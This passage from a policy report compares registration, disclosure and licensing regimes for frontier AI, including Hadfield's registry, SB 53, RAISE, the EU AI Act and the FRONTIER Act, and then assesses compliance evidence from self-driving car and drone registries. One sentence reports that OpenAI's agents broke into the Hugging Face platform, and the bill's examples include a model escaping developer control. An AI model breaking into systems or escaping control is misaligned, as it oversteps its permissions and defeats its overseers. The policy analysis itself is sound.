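A licensing office needs a test it trusts, and nobody has a very good one for frontier AI yet. Compulsory registration could start without one. Supporters argue that officials would learn enough from companies' reports to write sensible rules, or to decide that none are needed, without delaying harmless models in the meantime.

### Registration as groundwork

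The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed this argument furthest. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, borrows the idea of "legibility" from James Scott, who argued that a state can govern only what it can identify and record. Tax collectors needed maps of who owned each plot of land, and courts still need a name and address to deliver legal papers. Governments register companies, cars and medical devices for similar reasons, but Hadfield found no American registration regime specifically for AI.

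Frontier models are also harder for outsiders to study than most products. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but it can't buy the training process behind a frontier model, and university researchers can't afford to reproduce it. Governments therefore know mostly what developers have chosen to tell them. Compulsory registration would only partly solve this problem, because developers don't fully understand their models either and can report only what they have found out.

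In July 2023 Hadfield, the legal scholar Tino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the largest models. They suggested a threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because governments knew least about larger models. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that size.

Hadfield wants a separate register for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as signing contracts or buying goods. The register could link each agent to a responsible person or company, so that someone cheated by an agent would know whom to sue.

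### What developers would file

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked out the model registry in detail, with Hadfield among the co-authors. A developer would have to register a qualifying model before releasing it to the public. The entry would cover:

- the developer's identity and whether the model's weights are open
- the model's size, general design and functions
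- the hardware and computing power used to train it
- the amount, type and source of its training data
- the security protecting it from theft
- the tests the developer has run, and their results
- how the developer monitors the model after release

The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Twice a year it would either correct the entry or confirm that it was still accurate. It could group related models into a family and maintain entries only for the most capable ones, which would help with the near-weekly updates that make a permit for each model awkward.

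The government would run the registry and keep the information confidential. Companies could then disclose details they would never publish, but outside researchers couldn't spot mistakes in the filings or notice that officials had ignored a warning. A central file would also be an attractive target for spies.

A developer that broke the rules would pay a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover. If the fine were 1%, for example, a company with $10 billion in turnover would owe $100 million. By comparison, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

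Commercial customers would also have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers must check that a new worker has the right to work. Foreign developers would have to register if they wanted American business customers. Hadfield points out that this would create an "off-switch", because customers would have to stop using a model if officials suspended its registration. Software might check a model's status each time a customer used it, though a criminal running a downloaded copy would skip the check.

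### The disclosure laws

The American state laws rely more on publication than this registry would. California's SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish safety frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much the same but allows far less time to report incidents. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028. No other state had required such audits before, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. CSIS found that New York and California both considered compulsory outside checks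 but dropped them before their bills became law.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets before training, so the Commission could hear about a model months before its release, while a California report can appear on release day. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can classify smaller models as posing one.

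| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| Main filing | Public report on each new model; safety framework from large developers | Safety framework from large developers | Notice to the Commission |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's code of practice |
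| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these laws requires developers to wait for approval. But the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal after finding a serious problem, so the EU system gives regulators some of the power they would have under licensing.

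The revenue tests in the American laws leave a gap. A company could spend billions of dollars training a powerful model, use it only internally and sell almost nothing. In California it would escape the duties reserved for large developers, even though its model might be as dangerous as any on the market.

Disclosure laws are probably easier to defend under the US Constitution than licences, because they don't stop anyone from speaking, but courts can still block them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain kinds of content, because it considered those reports compelled speech on controversial subjects. A developer might make a similar argument against having to publish its opinions on catastrophic risk, but it would have more trouble objecting to a confidential filing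 about computing power.

### Suspension in Texas

Under Texas's self-certification law, SB 2807, companies have needed an authorisation since 28 May 2026 to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The state can't refuse a properly completed application, so its control over safety depends mainly on what officials can do after a company has filed.

The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) shows that this control is slow. Suppose the Texas DMV finds that Larkspur's robotaxis brake dangerously late in heavy rain, and Larkspur does nothing in the time allowed for repairs. The department then issues a decision to suspend. Larkspur has 10 days to request a review, and the department has another 10 to respond. The suspension takes effect only after that, so the cars could keep running for 20 days after the decision.

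Larkspur could then ask for a hearing. If the state's hearings office didn't hold it within 60 days of the department's final determination, Larkspur would automatically get its authorisation back. Because suspensions over paperwork are immediate, the department can take Larkspur's cars off the road faster for a missing document than for bad brakes.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill of this type is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with cosponsors from both parties. They drew it from the broader Great American AI Act draft, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Obernolte argued that it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules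 for advanced AI*, 2026).

The duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year.
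- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework is weak, the public learns little from the audit, so the verifier's judgement matters more. However, only the largest developers need a verifier.

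To register, a company files only its name, offices, major owners and contacts, and it renews the filing each year. The technical information goes into the published reports. Developers can redact those reports, but they must send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

Operating without a current registration would cost $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is trivial compared with $1 billion in AI spending, although the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. Commerce officials could raise the bill's thresholds to exempt small firms as computing got cheaper, but they couldn't lower them to cover a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

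The FRONTIER Act would not let the government block a model's release just because the developer had not proved it safe. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only over an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's examples include a model that helps build a biological weapon, or escapes its developer's control, in a way that could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people. The secretary could act during a model's development, and so could block its release in an emergency.

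A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. In most cases, the developer couldn't go to court until the secretary issued a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's version of an emergency power, the government would have only 72 hours before it had to persuade a judge. Violating an order under the bill could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

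The bill would also limit the White House's informal control over releases. No official, including the president, could use another power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason, such as trade policy, might still be able to restrict it.

The July bill would take away much of states' power to regulate developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, so it would probably displace most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. It sets no end date. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The article also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI's dangers.

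The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. One cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee to consider it that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

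### OpenAI's blueprint

The compulsory evaluation in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would go further than the bill. But the evaluators would have no power to block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the company could release it anyway. As Khan points out, the requirement would therefore work only if the testing centre had enough staff to finish on time. Five companies releasing models at once could overwhelm a small office, and all five could launch without a finished evaluation.

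The blueprint would also replace state laws with a federal one. Khan warns that if Congress overrode the states before the federal tests existed, neither system would work in the meantime. The blueprint relies on measures of "loss of control" and of AI systems improving themselves, but nobody has yet agreed on those measures.

Eight days later Anthropic published a rival plan that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Two leading developers accept compulsory testing but disagree about whether failing should have any automatic consequence.

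### Whether a registry only records the danger

An advocate of licensing could object that a registry informs officials about a disaster without giving them the power to prevent it. SB 53 is vulnerable to this objection. Suppose officials need 20 days to study a report and check its most worrying claim. If the report appears on release day, the public will have had the model for 20 days by the time they finish. Requiring the developer to file 30 days ahead would let officials finish 10 days before release, but SB 53 would still give them no power to halt it.

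Earlier filing and an emergency power would answer much of the objection. They wouldn't help with a danger that no tests had found, but a licensing office would probably miss that too. The objection still holds when the evidence is worrying but doesn't prove that a catastrophe is imminent. Registration would allow the model's release in that case, and suspending it later wouldn't recover weights that people had already downloaded. This is a good reason to prefer licensing for the few models that might help someone make a pathogen.

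A disclosure duty can also discourage testing. If a company must report the tests it runs but needn't run any particular ones, it may avoid a test that could produce an embarrassing result, especially since an injured person's lawyer might later obtain the result. Requiring a few basic tests would reduce the problem but make the registry more complicated.

SB 53's supporters see the law partly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early could lock in bad policy and waiting could expose people to serious harm. Disclosure lets a legislature learn while it waits, but this helps only if someone reads the reports and the legislature can act on them in time.

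### Whether registration leads to licensing

People who prefer voluntary schemes worry that once every company must have a registration number, a legislature can turn the register into a licensing system just by letting officials refuse to issue one.

Pesticide registration in the United States turned into a form of licensing. Under a 1947 law, if officials rejected a pesticide, its manufacturer could insist on registering it "under protest" and sell it anyway. Congress abolished that right in 1964. Manufacturers still "register" their pesticides, but the government can now refuse.

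Company law moved from individual approval to registration. A British business once needed a royal charter or its own act of Parliament to become a corporation, but from 1844 most could incorporate by registering. American AI bills have also become less strict. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it examined. Illinois's audits, however, are a step towards stricter oversight.

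Registration makes licensing easier, which Hadfield regards as an advantage. The registry's staff would gain expertise and could form the core of a future regulator if the evidence justified one. People who oppose licensing whatever the evidence shows therefore have good reason to oppose the registry too. That reason is weaker for people who are undecided, because the filings might equally show that most models don't need a licence.

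The more immediate risk is that officials start treating registration as permission without any change in the law, for example by delaying a filing they dislike. Hadfield's off-switch would make this tempting, since customers couldn't use a model until its registration was valid. A statute could prevent this by making registration take effect on filing and listing the only grounds for suspension. Texas has done the second. Its DMV can suspend an authorisation only in the ways the act sets out, so officials would need the legislature to grant them a wider veto over driverless cars.

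## How many self-driving vehicle companies took part

Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, said in its statement *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that only Waymo, Google's self-driving affiliate, published a safety self-assessment in the first months after NHTSA issued its guidance in September 2017. A year later, GM and Ford had also published assessments, bringing the total to three, according to Laing's *Few Carmakers Submit Self-Driving Car Safety Reports* (2018). California had given 55 companies permits to test by then, so the three made up about 5% of permit holders.

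Laing asked five other carmakers what they planned to do. Honda said it had "no plan to submit a self-assessment in the near future." Hyundai wasn't releasing anything yet. Volkswagen was concentrating its testing in Germany and promised to file when it tested in the United States. Toyota was still considering whether to file, and Fiat Chrysler said only that it would communicate with NHTSA "accordingly." None of the five complained about the cost or about giving away secrets. Volkswagen eventually filed. In August 2026, NHTSA's index still didn't include Honda, Toyota, Hyundai or Stellantis, the company that absorbed Fiat Chrysler, although it did include Motional, the driverless-car company Hyundai controls.

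NHTSA then started praising filers by name. Its *U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies for Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments* listed 12 in February 2019, and *Perspective on Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments* (Williams, 2019) listed 16 that June. If California still had about 55 permit holders, at most 29% of them had filed, since some of the 16 filers may not have held permits.

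In June 2020 NHTSA launched AV TEST, a voluntary programme that was easier for companies than writing a self-assessment. Companies and states gave NHTSA basic facts about road tests, which it put on a public map. Nine companies and eight states joined at the launch. The nine included Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, so some companies that wouldn't write a self-assessment were willing to supply a few facts. As with the self-assessments, the public had to take the companies at their word, as techyes pointed out.

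NHTSA's *Supporting Statement* (2021) still assumed that 60 developers would each file once every three years, or 20 filings a year. The agency received about four a year and later cut its estimate to match. The public paid too little attention to give companies much reason to hurry. The index had 33,832 page views from January 2018 to late December 2020, or about 31 a day.

As of its 2024 review, NHTSA knew of no company that had updated its whole self-assessment, and of only two that had added an appendix. It may have missed some updates, because its table lists only two filings from 2018 and 2019 combined, when at least 16 existed by June 2019. Some of those early filers had since closed, but others may have replaced theirs with a newer document without telling anyone.

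By August 2026, NHTSA's index listed 35 filers, but the links for nine of them were dead. It left out Bosch, which had filed jointly with Mercedes-Benz.

### What share of companies filed

In October 2024, NHTSA calculated that 27 of 59 developers, or 46%, had filed. To reach the total of 59, it combined the companies on its index, the holders of California permits and the companies that had reported crashes under its 2021 order, then removed those that no longer operated in the United States.

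This rate is probably a little too high, because the 59 companies include every filer still in business but leave out any developer that never filed, never held a California permit and never reported a crash. Four of the 27 filings also had dead links, and two others were only web pages with no structured assessment. Without those six, the rate falls to 21 out of 59, or 36%.

According to the California DMV (2026), 26 companies held permits to test with a safety driver on 23 October 2026. Eleven of them (42%) appeared by name among the filers on NHTSA's August index: Aurora, Kodiak, May Mobility, Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Nvidia, Plus, Pony.ai, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox. Two other permit holders, Audi and MOIA, belong to Volkswagen, and counting Volkswagen's filing for them raises the share to 13 of 26, or 50%.

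The same match works for companies at later stages. California keeps separate lists of companies that may test without a driver and companies that may deploy. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 16 companies that have filed plans telling emergency crews how to deal with their vehicles.

| Group in 2026 | Companies | On NHTSA's index | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
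| California permit to test with a driver | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| California permit to test without a driver | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| California permit to deploy | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Emergency plan on file in Texas | 16 | 11 | 69% |

The groups are small, but companies close to carrying public passengers seem much more likely to have filed. Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, since a company with two test cars has little to describe. Pressure from permit officials may also explain part of it.

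California's permit list and NHTSA's index are both imperfect denominators for the participation rate. California's list includes Qualcomm, a chipmaker that may never run a fleet, and leaves out companies that test only in other states. Until April 2026, California also barred automated trucks over 10,000 pounds, so truck developers such as Torc and Waabi had less reason to seek a permit there. NHTSA's index still lists companies that have left the business, such as GM, which has stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise.

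### Permit holders in California

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver in June 2026, down from a peak of 58. The DMV's own lists are shorter, with 30 names in March 2025 (California DMV, 2025) and 26 in October 2026. The peak may have been higher. CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021) counted 63 annual reports from permit holders in early 2021, though some of those companies may have given up their permits during the year.

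Whatever the exact peak, California received more than twice as many compulsory reports in one year as NHTSA's scheme attracted in seven.

The number of permits has probably fallen because companies closed, merged or gave up, not because they are disobeying the law. But the number can't prove compliance, because nobody has a list of companies that tested without permission. The best-known offender is Uber, which refused to seek a permit in 2016, arguing that its cars weren't autonomous because they needed constant supervision. The Assembly paper mentions no such cases. It reports that the DMV has acted against only two manufacturers, Pony.ai and Cruise, both of which held permits.

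Secret testing on public roads would be hard to sustain, because the cars carry conspicuous sensors and drive the same streets repeatedly, and employees can talk. The shortage of known cases is therefore decent evidence that companies get permits when they accept that their cars are autonomous, though it isn't evidence about companies that deny it.

### Authorised operators in Texas

Before Texas had a register, officials knew roughly who was operating but not on what scale. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported in October that Austin had about 125 automated vehicles, according to a city memorandum, but that the statewide number was unclear.

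Since 28 May 2026 anyone has been able to check online whether a company is authorised, according to the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). On its first day, the compulsory register listed 577 vehicles for Waymo, 317 for Avride, 47 for Nuro, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Amazon's Zoox, according to Quartz (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted the previous autumn that Tesla would have 500 robotaxis in Austin alone by the end of 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

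Waymo, Nuro and Zoox, which had published federal self-assessments, had 659 of the 1,018 vehicles in these five fleets in May, or 65%. Avride and Tesla, which had not, had the other 35%. Their share has probably grown since. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late November the state's list included 1,107 of Tesla's new Cybercabs, more than all five fleets combined had in May.

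A listed vehicle may not be on the road. Companies add and remove vehicles themselves, and Hale found that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs. Some of the rest may have been waiting to enter service, or riders may not have reported them.

It is too early to tell how many companies ignore the Texas requirement. By the end of November, the state had been enforcing it for only six months. Its complaint system is meant for serious safety problems, so a small unauthorised operator that never hurt anyone could go unnoticed for some time.

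### Tesla

Tesla is not in NHTSA's index, either among the current names or among the nine with dead links. It is therefore one of the largest companies in the field never to have taken part in the self-assessments, though it has taken part in at least one permit system.

Tesla has held a California permit to test with a safety driver since at least March 2018, when it appeared in wattev2buy's *DMV California list of permits for testing autonomous vehicles* (2018). In November 2026 it was on neither the state's driverless testing list nor its deployment list, so it can't lawfully run driverless taxis there.

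In August 2026 Nevada's transportation authority approved Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in the county that includes Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Tesla may run up to 5,000 vehicles in its first year, and the other two up to 1,000 each. So Tesla will apply for permission when it wants to enter a market and expects approval.

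Texas offers something close to a before-and-after test of voluntary disclosure. In May 2025, weeks before Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin, the city's fire and transportation departments told Fortune (2025) that Tesla had not sent them the emergency-crew guides they request from self-driving companies. The city could not require these guides. The 2025 act then made an emergency plan a condition of authorisation, and by the end of February 2026 the state had Tesla's plan on file. Tesla might have produced one anyway once its cars were carrying passengers, but the timing suggests that the law helped.

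Tesla had also not told the city how automated its cars would be. Engineers rate automation on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its set conditions. Texas authorisations cover only Levels 4 and 5.

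Tesla certified its Texas robotaxis as Level 4 after classifying its vehicles as Level 2, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Both classifications could be right, since a robotaxi confined to part of one city may run different software from a customer's car. But Texas uses self-certification, so it accepted the Level 4 classification based on Tesla's own statement.

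Tesla began offering rides in Austin on 3 September 2026 in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards. If it does, Tesla doesn't need an exemption, and the cap on exempt vehicles doesn't apply. NHTSA was investigating the certification within days of the launch. Regulators open such an investigation only when they think a certification might break federal rules (Fortune, 2026). Tesla could keep adding Cybercabs in Texas during the investigation.

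### How a product description decides who needs a permit

A company can avoid some permit requirements without hiding anything. California's permit system does not cover driver-assistance features that need constant human control or monitoring. The California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also defines testing as driving by a manufacturer's "employees, contractors, or designees", which would not normally include ordinary customers.

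Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary robotaxi company, sells 10,000 cars in California with software that can steer through city traffic. It calls the software Level 2 and tells owners to watch the road. Larkspur needs no testing permit for those cars and doesn't have to report their mileage to the DMV, even if it uses their data to improve the software. It then installs the same software in ten prototypes, hires safety drivers and announces that it is developing a driverless taxi. Those ten cars need a permit, although in both cases the car steers itself while a person sits behind the wheel.

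Officials would find Larkspur's description hard to challenge, since the SAE level depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. They could look for evidence in Larkspur's engineering documents or advertising. But they would first have to obtain the documents, and a company can always say that its advertisements describe a future product.

In Texas, Larkspur could avoid the authorisation requirement by keeping an employee in the driver's seat, because the rules cover only commercial trips without a human driver. TxDMV also exempts cars that people own and operate for personal use.

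This only works while somebody is in the car to supervise it. Once Larkspur wants to send out a taxi with an empty driver's seat, it can no longer say that a driver is watching the road. Tesla reached that point in Texas, where it had to claim Level 4 to get its authorisation. The Texas test is easier to enforce than one based on the designer's intentions, because a police officer can see an empty seat. But it doesn't cover supervised cars, however many there are and however much of the driving they do.

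Regulators can also write a reporting rule that applies under either label. NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems, so Tesla has to report qualifying crashes whichever label it uses. The Associated Press's *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported that federal regulators were investigating Tesla over late crash reports.

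## How many drone operators comply

Only a few companies run robotaxis, but hundreds of thousands of Americans fly drones, and nobody has a full list of these operators. Since 21 December 2015, except for a break in 2017, the FAA has required hobbyists to register if they fly a drone weighing between 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and 55 pounds. Hobbyists pay $5 and receive one number that covers every drone they own. Commercial operators must register each drone separately. Both kinds of registration last three years.

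### The gap in 2017

John Taylor, a drone hobbyist, challenged the rule in court. A 2012 act had barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft, and in May 2017 a federal appeals court held in *Taylor v. Huerta* that hobby registration was such a rule. The FAA then offered to refund hobbyists and delete their records. Congress restored the requirement that December. Commercial operators had to register throughout.

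This looks like a natural experiment, because the duty to register stopped and restarted within seven months. If people registered because they had to, new registrations should have fallen in May and recovered in December.

The FAA's published totals allow only a rough version of that test. The FAA's forecast for 2021 to 2041 lists 137,705 registered owners at the end of 2015 and about 1.14 million in late 2020. The agency's next forecast puts the registrations made before 12 December 2017 at about 800,000. The registry therefore grew by about 28,000 a month over the two years that included the gap, but by only about 9,000 a month over the next three years, when registration was compulsory throughout.

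That doesn't mean suspending the duty encouraged people to register. Many people already owned drones when the rule took effect, and they all had to sign up at about the same time. In its first 11 days, the registry gained about as many owners per day as it gained per month in 2020. Those days included Christmas, and registration was free for the first 30 days. The FAA thinks the free offer may have led some people to register without owning a drone.

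The timing of the gap creates another problem, because registrations peak in summer and around the winter holidays. The duty to register began four days before Christmas, lapsed in May and returned on 12 December, so the gap missed most of the holiday season. In a hypothetical case where 10,000 people register in November and 30,000 in December whatever the law requires, someone comparing those two months in 2017 would wrongly conclude that restoring the duty had tripled registrations.

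News coverage could have reduced registrations, because some owners learned from it that they no longer had to register, or increased them, because other owners learned or remembered that the registry existed. Refunds would have reduced the total, but it's impossible to tell from the total alone whether there was a wave of refunds or a slow month for new registrations. The hobby registry counts owners rather than drones, so a registered owner who buys four more drones doesn't change the total.

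The totals are therefore weak evidence of how many hobbyists would register without a legal duty. They do show that the initial rush of owners greatly affected the registry's size, so its early growth is a poor measure of compliance.

### The renewals of December 2020

The FAA added three years to every registration made before 12 December 2017, so about 800,000 came due in December 2020. During 2021 the running total of on-time renewals averaged about 99,000, and that of late renewals about 28,000. (The FAA describes these as monthly figures, but its charts show running totals.) Together they come to 127,000, or about 16% of the registrations due. The true share may differ slightly, because the totals include some renewals of newer registrations and the number of late renewals was still rising.

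By the end of 2021, 1.37 million hobbyists had registered at some point, but the FAA counted only 607,177 active registrations.

Most of those who didn't renew may have done nothing wrong, since people who have stopped flying don't have to register. The FAA suggested that inertia, loss of interest and a lack of opportunities to fly explained the low renewal rate. It also found duplicate and spurious entries in the registry. Some owners may have missed the deadline and registered again under a new number. Others may have moved to the commercial registry, which also lets them fly for fun. The FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024* found that 36% of respondents from the commercial registry had flown only for recreation that year.

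Evidence also suggests that people stop using their drones quickly. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), by ASSURE, a university research alliance that the FAA funds, tracked 3,235 drones by serial number, most of which were active for only about a month. But some owners may have flown out of range of the receivers, and others may have replaced their drones, in which case they still have to stay registered.

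In its 2025 compendium on drones and air taxis, the FAA acknowledged that some owners had let their registrations lapse by accident and were still flying. The compliance rate depends heavily on how many such owners there were. If a tenth of the 673,000 non-renewers were still flying drones that needed registration, and all the renewers were too, compliance in this group would be about 65%. If half of the non-renewers were still flying, it would be 27%. The renewal figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

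### The current totals

According to the FAA's 2026 compendium, 1.66 million hobbyists had registered by the end of 2025, but only about 323,000 had a valid registration that year. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* gives a higher count for November 2025, 371,334, which it takes from ASSURE's latest annual report.

The hobby registry is shrinking. In 2025 it gained an average of 4,782 new owners a month, but 7,689 registrations a month expired or were cancelled by their owners. Meanwhile, the commercial registry grew by 24,000 drones to about 424,000, according to Unmanned Airspace's report on the FAA's forecast.

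The FAA thinks recreational flying may be declining. Another possibility is that more hobbyists are flying unregistered, which the FAA can't rule out from its estimates of the number of drones. Its main estimate is the number of registered owners multiplied by the number of drones they report in a survey. People who never registered aren't counted among the owners and don't get the survey. Only 24.3% of the registered owners invited to the 2024 survey answered it, and keen flyers may have been more likely to reply.

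The FAA's main estimate for 2025 is 1.59 million hobby drones in the compendium's text but 1.55 million in its table. The FAA also gives average numbers of drones within the regulated weight range, which are 2.8 per owner for most owners and 5.0 for those with the most registered equipment. Those averages give a total of only about 0.96 million. The FAA's low estimate is 0.41 million. Its high estimate, 1.93 million, assumes that nobody who ever registered has stopped flying.

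People have earned more than 1.25 million certificates by passing the FAA's safety test for hobbyists, but these never expire, so the total isn't a better count of active flyers.

### Flights near airports

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by observing drones in the air. Drone pilots usually get the FAA's permission to fly near an airport through LAANC, an automated system that can approve routine requests almost immediately. The FAA divides the airspace into squares and sets a maximum height for drones in each one. Permission to fly is separate from registration, so a registered owner can still break these rules, but observing flights near airports shows how well drone pilots comply when permission is easy to request.

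In 2019 researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University set up a radio receiver near Daytona Beach airport in Florida to detect drones made by DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American market. They compared 30 days of flights in August and September with the records of LAANC, the FAA's automated system for authorising drone flights in controlled airspace. *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* reports that only 19 of 271 flights, or 7%, matched an authorisation for that time and place.

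About a third of the flights also went above the map's height limits. In the journal version of the study, *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Wallace, Robbins and colleagues (2020) counted 41 flights above 500 feet, where drones pose more danger to crewed aircraft. They called for more training, deterrence and enforcement.

The 7% figure comes from one airport and one brand of drone, at a time when hobbyists had been able to use LAANC for only a few weeks. It may also leave out some lawful flights, because the FAA grants other kinds of permission that LAANC doesn't record.

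ASSURE made a similar comparison at three airports in 2023 and 2024. It used receivers that pick up Remote ID, the radio signal that most registered drones must broadcast.

| Airport | Flights detected | Share matching a LAANC authorisation | Share going above the map's height limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 19% | 53% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 53% | 48% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 32% | 26% |

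The 19% for Columbus comes from ASSURE's chart. The text gives a count of 33 matching flights, which would be only 8%, but that count doesn't fit the other numbers for the airport.

At Daytona Beach, the share of matching flights rose from 7% in 2019 to 53% in 2024. Pilots had probably become more familiar with LAANC, but the two studies detected different groups of drones. The 2019 receiver picked up DJI drones whether or not they used Remote ID, while the 2024 receivers picked up only drones that broadcast it. Pilots who follow the Remote ID rule may be more likely to follow other rules.

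Some of the unmatched flights were probably legal. At Daytona Beach, a drone regularly surveyed the construction site of an Amazon warehouse next to the airport, and ASSURE thought these flights likely had separate permission. But ASSURE found that LAANC approvals clustered at the edges of the airport zones, while many of the detected flights were closer to the airports. Many pilots near the airports therefore had either another kind of permission or none.

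Aloft, a company that provides LAANC authorisations, estimated that only 20–30% of drone flights in controlled airspace had one. It used radar data from airports in Las Vegas and near Washington, which should include drones that don't broadcast Remote ID. It had to estimate total authorisations from its own market share, so the 20–30% figure is wrong if its share is different at those airports. Aloft also has a commercial interest in more pilots using LAANC.

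### Height limits

Drones must generally stay below 400 feet even away from airports. Of 6,037 flights in ASSURE's 2025 study, about 22% went higher, including 13% that reached 500 feet or more. Some of these were legal, because commercial pilots can fly higher near tall structures. Expensive models used mostly for commercial work were less likely to go above 500 feet, so ASSURE suspected that hobbyists made most of the high flights. It couldn't confirm this, because Remote ID doesn't show why someone is flying.

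ASSURE's much larger follow-up study had 166 receivers at 64 locations, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. It found that 58% of the activity it recorded within the mapped zones around airports was above the height limit. Only 5.3% of all activity was above 500 feet, so many of the violations near airports were probably at fairly low heights. Low flights can still be dangerous near airports, where the limit can be zero in squares close to a runway.

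The 58% figure may not be comparable with the percentages in the table. The table counts flights, while the new figure seems to count the position readings that drones send throughout a flight, so it would reflect how much time drones spent where they shouldn't have been. At Daytona Beach in 2024, for example, 48% of flights broke the height limit at some point, but 89% of position readings came from above it. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic*, the project's official page, describes the new findings as preliminary and mentions problems with data quality.

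### Remote ID

The FAA has fully enforced Remote ID since 16 March 2024. A drone that needs registration must have Remote ID built in or carry an add-on module. Without either, it can fly only at approved sites, many of which belong to model aircraft clubs.

By April 2025, half of commercial registrations listed Remote ID equipment (207,665 of 415,095), according to figures the FAA gave ASSURE. Among hobbyists, the share was 31% (139,166 of 456,169).

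These shares are not compliance rates, because hobbyists who fly only at approved sites don't need Remote ID equipment. In the FAA's 2024 survey, 16% of hobbyists made at least 90% of their flights at those sites. Other owners may have a drone that broadcasts properly but haven't added it to their registration. ASSURE thinks this is common, because data from its receivers suggest that more drones have Remote ID than the registry shows.

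The true compliance rate could also be lower than these figures suggest. Owners who never registered aren't in the registration totals, and ASSURE's receivers can't detect a drone that doesn't broadcast. Measuring Remote ID compliance would require detecting drones another way, such as by radar, and checking how many of them were broadcasting.

### Registration in Europe

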